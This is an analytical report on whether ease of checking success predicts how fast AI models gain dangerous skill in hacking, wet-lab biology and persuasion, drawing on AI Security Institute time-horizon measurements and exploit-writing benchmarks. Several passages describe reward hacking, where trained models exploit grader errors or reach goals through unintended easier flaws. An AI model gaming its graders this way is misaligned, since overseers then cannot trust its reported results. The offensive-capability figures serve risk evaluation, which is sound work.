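# Ease of checking success as a predictor of dangerous AI capabilities in hacking, biology and persuasion

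## The claim and what it predicts for misuse

AI systems improve faster at some tasks than at others, and one explanation is that a computer can check success more easily on some tasks. A computer can test a program in seconds, but finding out whether a cell culture will grow or whether a speech changed anyone's mind takes longer and usually needs people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now gain much of their skill by practising on tasks that a computer can grade. Some skills can be dangerous, so developers and governments test new models for the help they might give with computer intrusion, biological weapons and political manipulation. If practice on computer-graded tasks determines how fast models improve, their hacking skill should grow faster than their laboratory or persuasive skill.

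### Training on checked attempts

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and later learns through practice. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the practice loop. The training program draws a question and has the model write several answers. A verifier, a procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded, scores each answer 1 for success or 0 for failure. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the successful ones more likely and answers like the failed ones less likely, and draws another question. *Tulu 3* (2024), a set of open training recipes, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A year later, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the major new stage of training in 2025, in a review that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) excerpted.

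A model can learn a task without being shown how to do it. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct final answers and a fixed layout, but did not constrain its reasoning. Its average score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. They attribute this gain to hard questions, enough computing power and a "reliable verifier". Of these, the verifier is the requirement that restricts where the method can be used. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the method as naturally suited to fields like mathematics and programming, where such verifiers exist.

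A verifier is not enough by itself. In the common version of the method, each attempt is scored only relative to the other attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts fail or all pass. If the model succeeds with probability *p* and makes 16 attempts, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure is 1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. This is 81% when *p* is 10%, about 15% when *p* is 1%, and under 2% when *p* is 0.1%. A weak model can therefore learn almost nothing from a perfectly checkable task, because it so rarely succeeds.

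The remedy is to make many attempts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a run with 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts, per training step. The paper charts 30 steps, which comes to about 750,000 attempts. The run cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller, and the larger model's score on a test of long programming jobs rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Coding made up 68% of the tasks and cybersecurity 4%.

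### The verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned the pattern into a general claim. He starts from the observation that solving and checking can take very different amounts of work. A Sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check. A new diet is quick to propose, and then it takes years to learn whether the diet does people any good. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability, for Wei, has five parts:

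1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions, where a cruder one would only sort them into passes and failures.

Wei gives no unit for verifiability, so "proportional" should not be read literally. His main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks (standard tests), and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he concedes, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The record of solved benchmarks therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks that could have counted against the law. The better argument for the law is that fast, clean checks allow many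 rounds of adjustment, with a lot of information in each.

Noise can do worse than slow training down. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no fixed checker can be right across a whole task when people disagree about what a good answer is. A reward drawn from human preferences reflects the same disagreement. A checker can also be perfectly consistent and still wrong. In the language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an answer is correct only if every replacement in a chain is right, but the verifier checks only the last pair, so a model can collect more reward without giving more correct answers.

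Developers increasingly use a second language model as the grader where no definitive check exists. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two such graders on medical and scientific questions. The weaker grader agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements and the stronger on 92%. Training with the stronger grader reduced the model's exploitation of grading errors, but throughout training, the panel still rejected some of the work that the grader newly credited. Model graders therefore widen the range of tasks a model can be trained on, but grading is noisier on the added tasks.

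### Three uses of a check

A check on success can supply the reward during training, let a user pick a working attempt from many at run time, and let evaluators measure how good a model has become. Discussions of "verifiable domains" tend to treat these uses as one, though a domain can be well suited to one and poorly suited to another.

The first case is run-time search, in which a model attempts a task many times and the user keeps what works. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, fifty independent attempts contain at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. But the user needs a way to check the attempts, because otherwise they can't tell the good ones, typically two or three, from the rest. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which had language models check other models' answers, found larger gains on puzzles such as Sudoku, where checking is much easier than solving,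 than on matrix multiplication, where it isn't. This kind of search also doesn't require general skill. Wei gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks its way to a good answer on a single open problem. An attacker trying to break into one particular program similarly has a single problem to solve.

Training also requires many different tasks, with a reliable verdict on each. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether models can write exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a vulnerability (a flaw in software) to gain an unauthorised ability. An automatic test first confirms that the attack worked. A second model then reads the record of the attempt to check whether it used the intended flaw or an easier one nearby. A success through the easier flaw would still serve an attacker, but it is an error in data used for training or measurement.

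Measurement is the least demanding use of success checks, because evaluators need hundreds or thousands of verdicts while trainers need hundreds of thousands. A randomised trial can measure persuasion quite well, even though no campaigner can try fifty speeches on a voter who forgets each one before hearing the next, then keep the best. Hacking has nearly the opposite problem, because its checks work so well for training and search that models outgrow the tests. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater of the security company Armadin said his company's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He also thought the field was very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

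### Four activities compared

The table applies Wei's properties to four activities relevant to misuse. The entries are judgements, and a specialist could dispute several of them.

| | Writing an exploit | Intruding into a live network | Wet-lab biology | Changing beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | High: the program gains the forbidden ability or does not | High for gaining access, lower for staying unnoticed | High once the result is in | Disputed: a survey answer, a vote and a lasting belief differ |
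| Speed | Seconds | Hours to weeks | Days to weeks | Minutes for a survey answer, months for a vote |
| Scalability | Thousands at once | Few: real targets are scarce and defenders react | Tens to hundreds, within bench capacity | Thousands, within the supply of participants |
| Low noise | Good, apart from shortcuts | Middling: luck and defenders affect the result | Middling to poor: a bad plan and a clumsy hand can look alike | Poor for any one person, good for large averages |
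| Continuous reward | Partial: intermediate steps can count | Partial: steps completed | Often good: yields and growth come in degrees | Good: attitude scales have many points |

The first column shows why the security researcher Sean Heelan calls exploit development the ideal case in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. An exploit makes software do something it should forbid, so one can test it by running it and checking whether that happened. Heelan distinguishes this from intrusion, because an attacker can search for an exploit offline, on a private copy of the software, and use it afterwards. Inside someone else's network, a wrong step may alert the defenders and end the whole attempt.

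Wei's list does not include the ability to start a new attempt, but Karpathy's does. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says a practice environment has to be "resettable", as well as efficient and rewardable. A live network is not resettable. A cyber range, a simulated network in which an attack has many steps, is resettable, but there is some doubt about how closely it resembles a defended company's network.

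Of the four columns, belief change scores best on continuous reward and worst on noise, so it should be treated separately from biology as well as from hacking. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used language models to rate 17,951 job tasks from an American occupational database for how feasible they would be to train by reinforcement learning. Computer and mathematical occupations were the highest-scoring group. Microbiologists ranked high on an older index of general exposure to AI but low on this one. Mental health counsellors, whose work consists of conversation meant to change people, scored five to seven points above the median on a 100-point scale. The index is not proof, because it automatically gives zero to any task that needs a body, which determines much of the laboratory result in advance, and nobody has yet compared the scores with what AI systems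 went on to learn.

A rough way to compare hacking, biology and persuasion is to count how many attempts at each could be made and checked for success in 30 days with $1 million.

Exploit attempts have an actual price, taken from an experiment by Heelan. He set agents to attack a flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs web code, and capped most runs at 30 million tokens (fragments of text), or about $30 with one of his two models. The agents solved most of the challenges in under an hour. At $30 an attempt, the budget covers about 33,000 attempts, which 46 machines working in parallel could finish within the month. Xiaomi's larger training run works out at roughly $3.50 an attempt across all its tasks, and at that price the budget would cover about 290,000 attempts.

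The other prices are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and round. They put an authorised exercise against a defended network at two weeks and $25,000 of staff time, and each biological design at $1,500 to build and test, also over two weeks, in batches of a few hundred. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a project with a batch of that size, in which researchers generated thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that attack bacteria and tested nearly 300. A conversation with a paid participant, followed immediately by a survey, is assumed to cost $10, with a new batch of participants every day.

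| Activity | Checked attempts in a month | Successive rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit | 33,000 | Up to 720 |
| Intruding into a live network | 40 | 2 |
| Wet-lab biology | 670 | 2 |
| Changing beliefs | 100,000 | 30 |

The raw count misleadingly puts persuasion ahead of exploits. Suppose that people's answers on a 100-point attitude scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that one way of arguing moves them 2 points more than another. Detecting that difference by the usual standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real effect) takes about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/2)², or 1,570 people for each way of arguing. The 100,000 conversations are then enough for about 32 comparisons. Training is still possible, because it can average the noise over many conversations without settling each comparison, but the noise means it needs more of them.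 If the goal is a belief that lasts a month, the number of rounds also falls from 30 to one.

These sums depend heavily on the assumed test conditions. If a cyber range that resets in an hour replaced the live network, the number of attempts would rise from 40 to thousands. Using simulated people instead of paid participants would make persuasion cost nearly as little to check as code, though their opinions may be a poor guide to those of real people.

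### Level, growth and distance from danger

The number of attempts a model can make per month affects how fast a skill grows, but has much less effect on the skill's current level, since a model can reach a high level in a subject by reading about it. Biology is the obvious example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models already outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In hacking, it reports that models moved from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to their first expert-level tasks in 2025. Someone who looked only at skill levels might well have judged biology more urgent than hacking.

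Danger depends on a third quantity, the distance between the present level and the level at which serious harm becomes feasible. Developers' safety policies call such levels capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards when they are reached. If a skill doubles every *D* months and has to grow by a factor *F* to reach its threshold, it gets there after *D* × log₂*F* months. A hacking skill that doubles every 6 months and stands at one sixty-fourth of its threshold needs six doublings, or 36 months. A biological skill that doubles every 18 months but stands at half its threshold needs one doubling, or 18 months. These numbers are invented, but a slower-growing skill could reach its threshold first. The verifier's law doesn't rule this out, because it concerns *D* and doesn't specify *F*.

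Thresholds for dangerous capabilities in the three fields are measured in different units. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists examples such as advising a nonexpert through the production and release of a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws. Its example for persuasion is effect per dollar, such as the number of votes changed for a given sum, so a model could cross that threshold by becoming cheaper without becoming more eloquent.

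The distance to harm also depends on who is using the model. CSIS compares the harmful outcome to a gate and the actor's resources to a ladder, to which AI adds rungs. A state laboratory already has most of the resources it needs, while a novice may lack materials, equipment and hands-on skill, none of which a chatbot supplies. CSIS also expects AI's dangerous capabilities to emerge fastest in hacking, partly because training favours skills that are easy to validate and partly because the whole operation happens on computers. The second reason would make hacking more dangerous than biology at equal skill, even if the verifier's law were false.

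### Four predictions

Applied to misuse, the law yields four predictions that evidence can contradict.

1. Hacking skill grows faster than wet-lab skill and persuasive skill.
2. Within hacking, the most checkable parts grow fastest, so exploit writing should outpace intrusion into live networks.
3. Targeted training pays off most where checking is cheap.
4. Making checks cheaper speeds up a domain.

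The first is the most quoted and the hardest to test. Researchers track hacking by time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes at a stated success rate, and report how long that length takes to double. Biology studies usually report uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than with other resources such as the internet. Persuasion studies report points on an attitude scale. A time horizon can keep doubling for years, but an attitude scale stops at 100, so comparing growth rates directly would favour hacking whether or not the prediction is true. A fair test has to measure whether each skill improves steadily from one generation of models to the next, and whether the improvement holds outside the easily graded version of the task.

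Fast growth in hacking may instead reflect training spending, if companies spend more where success is easy to check. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* attributes to Karpathy the view that verifiable domains attract training environments and therefore get the steepest gains. Xiaomi's mix of tasks fits this view, since code is its largest category and it has none for laboratory work or persuasion. A laboratory that spent as much on biology might see gains there too. The second prediction suffers less from this problem, because the same companies train models on every part of hacking, though they may not spend equally on each part. The third deals with it more directly, since an experimenter can hold the training budget fixed and compare the gains.

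Transfer, in which training on one kind of task improves skill at another, could also undermine the first two predictions. A participant in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* asked in 2025 how well training on games and simulated environments transfers to messy real-world tasks, and noted that outsiders cannot easily find out because they do not know what a model was trained on. If transfer is strong, training on programming would also improve live intrusion, experimental planning and perhaps argument. The gaps in capability between domains would then close, even though checking success in them would be as slow as before.

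The fourth prediction comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the domain stays the same and only the check changes. Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing work in advance. With an answer key, checking a mathematics problem only requires comparing two numbers, and with good test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it. A robotic laboratory that returns results overnight would do something similar for biology, and a record of which messages people clicked on would do so for persuasion. If checking becomes easier in a domain but progress does not speed up, something else was holding it back.

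## How fast hacking skill has grown: the UK AI Security Institute's measurements

We need a growth rate for hacking skill to test the first prediction. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tracks the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can finish alone. That length had been doubling every few months until two models released in spring 2026 finished much longer tasks than the trend implied.

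### How AISI computes a cyber time horizon

AISI measures hacking skill with its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. Some tasks require reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and others require attacking websites. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the full suite has 96 tasks. A data analyst who knows little about security could do the easiest ones, while the hardest normally require someone with more than ten years of experience in the field.

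Each task has a length in human time. For over a third of the tasks AISI timed experts as they worked, and for the rest it relied on experts' estimates. Models then attempt the tasks, and from their success rates AISI estimates how long a task each model can complete with a given probability. METR, a research non-profit that measures software skill in much the same way, fits a logistic curve to each model's results, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One way to write such a curve is

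*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of completing a task that takes an expert *t* minutes, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which *p* equals 0.8, which works out at *h* × 4^(−1/β). If β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model that manages five-hour tasks half the time manages one-hour tasks four times in five. As long as β stays the same from model to model, the two horizons double at the same rate. In November 2025 AISI did find the same doubling time for both.

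For its main results, AISI uses the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. The model works through a simple scaffold, the program that lets it run commands and read the output. The token limit keeps old and new models comparable. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. On its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that models would still improve with more.

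Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date, *H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*D*), where *m* is the number of months since the start and *D* is the doubling time. This is equivalent to fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model and does not offer it as a forecast.

### Two estimates and a break from both

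In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A doubling time of *D* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) a year, which is 2.8 for 8 months and 5.9 for 4.7 months.

The estimate nearly halved in three months, so it is not very settled. AISI checked whether any one model was responsible for the later figure by leaving out each model in turn, and the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the number of models is small, and this check can't detect an error that affects all of them.

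Then came Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and an example gives an idea of how far they departed from the trend. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, about 6.3 months later. At 4.7 months per doubling, a horizon of 16 minutes grows in that time to

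16 × 2^(6.3/4.7) ≈ 40 minutes.

At 8 months per doubling, 16 minutes grows to 28 minutes. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the token budget. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token cap. Growing from 16 minutes to eight hours takes log₂(480/16), or 4.9 doublings, which is 23 months at 4.7 months per doubling. At that rate, models would have reached eight-hour tasks at the end of August 2027.

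The example starts from one model's score, whereas AISI's trend line is fitted to several models, some above it and some below. Sonnet 4.5 probably lies below the line, since AISI elsewhere describes it as a "sub-cyber-frontier model", meaning that models better at hacking were already available. A higher starting point would raise the forecast for April. But for the forecast to reach eight hours at the February rate, the line would have had to be at about 190 minutes in September 2025, twelve times Sonnet 4.5's score. The choice of starting model does not plausibly explain so large a gap.

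A second developer's model has performed about as well as Mythos Preview. It scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, in an AISI evaluation of 30 April cited by *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a 2026 paper on the governance of offensive AI. But two models released within weeks of each other are weak evidence for a new growth rate, and AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a faster trend or an isolated break from the earlier one.

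Results since the summer suggest that progress continued, but they are in other units and can't be converted into a doubling time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the challenges Irregular rates easy, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top tier. AISI's own newest result, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reports that both models, with their safeguards off, solved a cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive as saying that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

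### How much the measurements can bear

Six tasks are too few to establish that a model is 80% reliable at eight hours. Suppose that a model either can or cannot do a given task, and that AISI's six are a random draw from all the eight-hour hacking tasks it might have chosen. A model able to do only 61% of such tasks would still pass all six about one time in twenty. But the results are strong evidence against an 80% horizon of 40 minutes. With β at 0.86, a model with that horizon would succeed on roughly 32% of eight-hour tasks and pass all six about one time in a thousand. The results are therefore good evidence of a break from the trend, but its size is very uncertain.

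The size stays unknown because the suite's tasks are too easy to measure it. The position of a logistic curve depends on the task lengths at which a model starts to fail. If the model hardly fails even on the longest task, which in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, a horizon of 15 hours fits the results about as well as one of 150. METR has the same problem with its software tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at recent rates.

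Many of the human completion times are estimates rather than measurements. AISI has only a few timed baselines for its six longest tasks, and in a January 2026 update to its method, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Errors in these times affect the estimated growth rate less than the length of the horizons. If experts overestimate every task by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

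An error in estimates of how long tasks take would distort the doubling time if it grew with task length. If models advance from 15-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks in 20 months, that is five doublings at 4 months each. But if the eight-hour tasks would really take an expert four hours, there were only four doublings, at 5 months each. Timed baselines are scarcest for long tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test one version of this problem, in which the people METR timed on harder tasks were also more skilled.

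Some doublings may also require larger gains in ability than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If hacking tasks behave similarly, which nobody seems to have checked, modest gains in ability would sharply raise a horizon in the tens of minutes. Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon falls in that range, so some of the apparent drop in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 may come from using human time as the scale. Mythos Preview's results on eight-hour tasks are well beyond that range.

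The time a task takes people is a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. AISI says that models fail at some tasks people do quickly and easily complete others that people find difficult. Irregular's figures show a somewhat similar pattern, with GPT-6 Astra doing better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

The token cap, by contrast, probably makes the measured growth look slower than it is. AISI reports that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a fixed cap holds back the newest models most. Attackers who can pay for more tokens can exceed that cap.

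The suite's tasks are static targets with no defenders, whereas real attackers do face them. The two simulated networks AISI was using in the spring also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore makes no claim about how growth in the horizon carries over to defended systems.

### A second estimate

Lyptus Research, a not-for-profit group in Australia, made its own measurement. The group grew out of work by Sean Peters, and *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* describes its history. In June 2025, Peters applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks. He found that the best models could complete tasks that take people 6 minutes with 50% success, and that this task length was doubling roughly every 5 months. *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists the weaknesses of that first attempt, including that each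 model had only one try at each task.

The later study was considerably larger, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The first figure is close to what the endpoints imply. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of 30 seconds, and the best models of February 2026 had one of about three hours. That 360-fold increase is 8.5 doublings in 84 months, or one every 9.9 months.

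Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens per task to 10.5 hours with 10 million. That increase of 1.8 doublings is equivalent to ten months of model progress at the recent rate Lyptus measured. By comparison, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by 5.7 months, or one doubling.

The time horizons in the two studies are not directly comparable because Lyptus uses 50% success and AISI uses 80%. If the fivefold ratio between the two criteria holds, Lyptus's three hours correspond to an 80% horizon of a little under 40 minutes in February 2026. That is close to the trend in the worked example, and it makes a true starting point of 190 minutes in September 2025 very hard to believe.

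Lyptus's result is only partly independent of AISI's. Lyptus used its own experts and a different budget, but it borrowed the same general method and tested models from the same few developers. Any flaw in measuring difficulty by how long tasks take humans would therefore affect both results. Still, their agreement makes it unlikely that AISI's figure comes from an odd choice of tasks.

### Hacking against software engineering

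Hacking skill has clearly grown fast, but it is harder to tell whether it has grown faster than other skills. The closest comparison is ordinary programming. AISI recalculated the trend in METR's software data at 80% success, starting from OpenAI's o1-preview in late 2024, and found a doubling time of 4.2 months.

| Estimate | Skill | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
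| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | To November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus | Hacking | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus | Hacking | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR | Software | 50% | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR's data, AISI's calculation | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

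The software doubling time of 4.2 months falls within the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI found for hacking when it left out one model at a time. Hacking kept pace with general software skill, and these estimates don't show that it pulled ahead. Adding Mythos Preview shortens the software doubling time only to 4.0 months, while the same model was far above the trend in hacking. This is only weak evidence that hacking pulled ahead, because both test suites are near the limit of what they can measure.

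These measurements are weak evidence for the verifier's law. A computer can check a working program about as easily as a working exploit, so the law implies that programming and hacking skill should grow at similar rates, and the measurements show that they do. But the rates would also be similar if hacking were largely an application of programming skill, however the models had learned to program. The first prediction also compares hacking with wet-lab biology and persuasion, and AISI's figures here cover only hacking's side of that comparison.

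The timing of the speed-up is somewhat better evidence. Lyptus's doubling time fell from 9.8 months over the whole period to 5.7 in recent years, and the software figure fell from 7 to 4.2. Both shortened by a factor of about 1.7, over roughly the years when developers scaled up reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicts that software growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than they do. If that is right, the recent doubling times partly reflect a one-time increase in spending, and extending them for several years would overstate future hacking skill. Reasoning models also brought longer thinking at run time, and the timing alone can't show how much of the speed-up came from that rather than from the training.

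AI skill may also grow much faster on graded tasks than on the real work those tasks represent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated on METR's scale with what OpenAI and Google report for AI on their internal research tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. The ratios are rough because the extrapolated horizons are estimates derived from a general index of capability. Still, a factor of 33 is five doublings, or 21 months of growth at the software rate. Nobody has published the same comparison for hacking, where the equivalent of messy internal research is an attack on a company that is trying to stop it.

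## Writing exploits compared with finding vulnerabilities

The second prediction is that AI improves fastest at the parts of hacking where success is easiest to check. Exploit writing and vulnerability discovery are a good test because the same companies train the same models on both, but success is much easier to check in exploit writing. Anyone can run an exploit and see whether it works. A reported vulnerability may be a false alarm, a repeat of a known flaw or a bug too trivial to help an attacker, and somebody usually has to study the code to find out. There is no way to check a claim that a program has no further flaws. The verifier's law therefore implies that exploit writing should have improved faster than discovery.

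### Buying exploits with tokens

In January 2026, Heelan ran his experiment on QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. He built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave them a flaw for which no public exploit existed, and set six scenarios with different defences and goals. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. In the hardest one, GPT-5.2 had to write a file from a version of the interpreter that had no file functions, with several modern defences in place. It succeeded in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 counting the other agents Heelan ran in parallel.

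A program checked every exploit by running it, so nobody had to review them. Heelan argues from this that governments and companies should start planning for a time when an attacker's output depends on how many tokens it can use rather than how many hackers it employs. For a task to reach that point, an agent must be able to search for solutions without human help and have an accurate, fast and automatic way to check them. If the check is inaccurate, somebody has to sort the working exploits from the rest. If it is slow, the agent has to wait for the result before it can improve on its last attempt. If a person has to do the checking, the number of staff limits output again, however cheap tokens become.

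Heelan could keep solving harder challenges by spending more, until his budget ran out. But he points out that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the defences.

*ExploitGym* later provided a better test of the claim about spending. In a run that allowed six hours per task, Mythos Preview had 127 successes after two hours and 204 after six. Claude Opus 4.6 had 15 after two hours and 16 after six, and its count had nearly stopped rising within the first 30 minutes. Both models faced the same check, but extra time produced many more exploits only for Mythos Preview, which could already make progress on hard tasks.

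Heelan applies his claim to finding vulnerabilities as well as writing exploits. One of his own agents had discovered the QuickJS flaw, and he cites OpenAI's finding that its Aardvark project turned up more and better bugs as it used more tokens. Unlike with exploits, however, someone still has to sort the results.

### Three ways to score an exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives the code change that fixed the flaw, has 300 turns, and faces the same defences as a real attacker. The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The grader tests the higher capabilities with random challenges that change each round, and a model must pass all three rounds to get credit. Across the main runs, 429 submissions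 got no credit because they contained memory addresses that the model had leaked once or guessed, and those addresses had changed by the next round.

Models' ability to crash V8 poorly predicted their ability to exploit it. Counting the best of three attempts, Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 flaws and reached full code execution on 18. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 and Opus 4.7 triggered 24, but neither reached full code execution on any. In a variant that prompted models to continue or to wrap up, Mythos Preview reached it on 16. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combines the two variants and reports that Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 21 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so only with OpenAI's own coding tool, on one flaw according to Lee and Brumley's paper and on two according to the public leaderboard.

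A run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, so three runs on each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 successes. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because Lee and Brumley didn't test whether its exploits would work outside their fixed setup.

*ExploitGym* is broader, with 898 flaws in ordinary applications, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an exploit that retrieves a secret string. In the main test, the usual defences are off and the model has one attempt of two hours. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and Opus 4.6 solved 15. These totals exclude successes that the AI judge rejected for using a different flaw. Including them brings the top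 two models close together, with 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. *ExploitGym* also reports a rerun of the solved tasks with defences on, in which Mythos Preview solved 45, GPT-5.5 solved 21 and Opus 4.6 solved none.

The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built the original version from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. A model attacks a simulated copy, and its score is the value of what it steals. The reward is continuous, which is one of the properties on Wei's list, because a better exploit takes more money from the same contract.

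Cheng and colleagues' 2026 version includes only 12 contracts, all with exploits that became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the simulated money stolen has doubled every 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. A year of growth at that rate would multiply the total by about 145,000, so the total can't be a measure of skill in any ordinary sense. With so few contracts, a single one holding a lot of money can largely determine the total, and Mythos Preview's lead came largely from contracts that other models failed to exploit at all.

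| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | SCONE-bench (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 41 flaws in V8 | 898 flaws in applications, V8 and Linux | 12 smart contracts |
| Must the model find the flaw? | No | No | Yes |
| Usual software defences | On | Off in the main test | Not applicable |
| Attempts counted | Best of 3 | 1 | Best of 8 |
| Score | 16 capabilities | Secret string, then an AI judge | Simulated money stolen |
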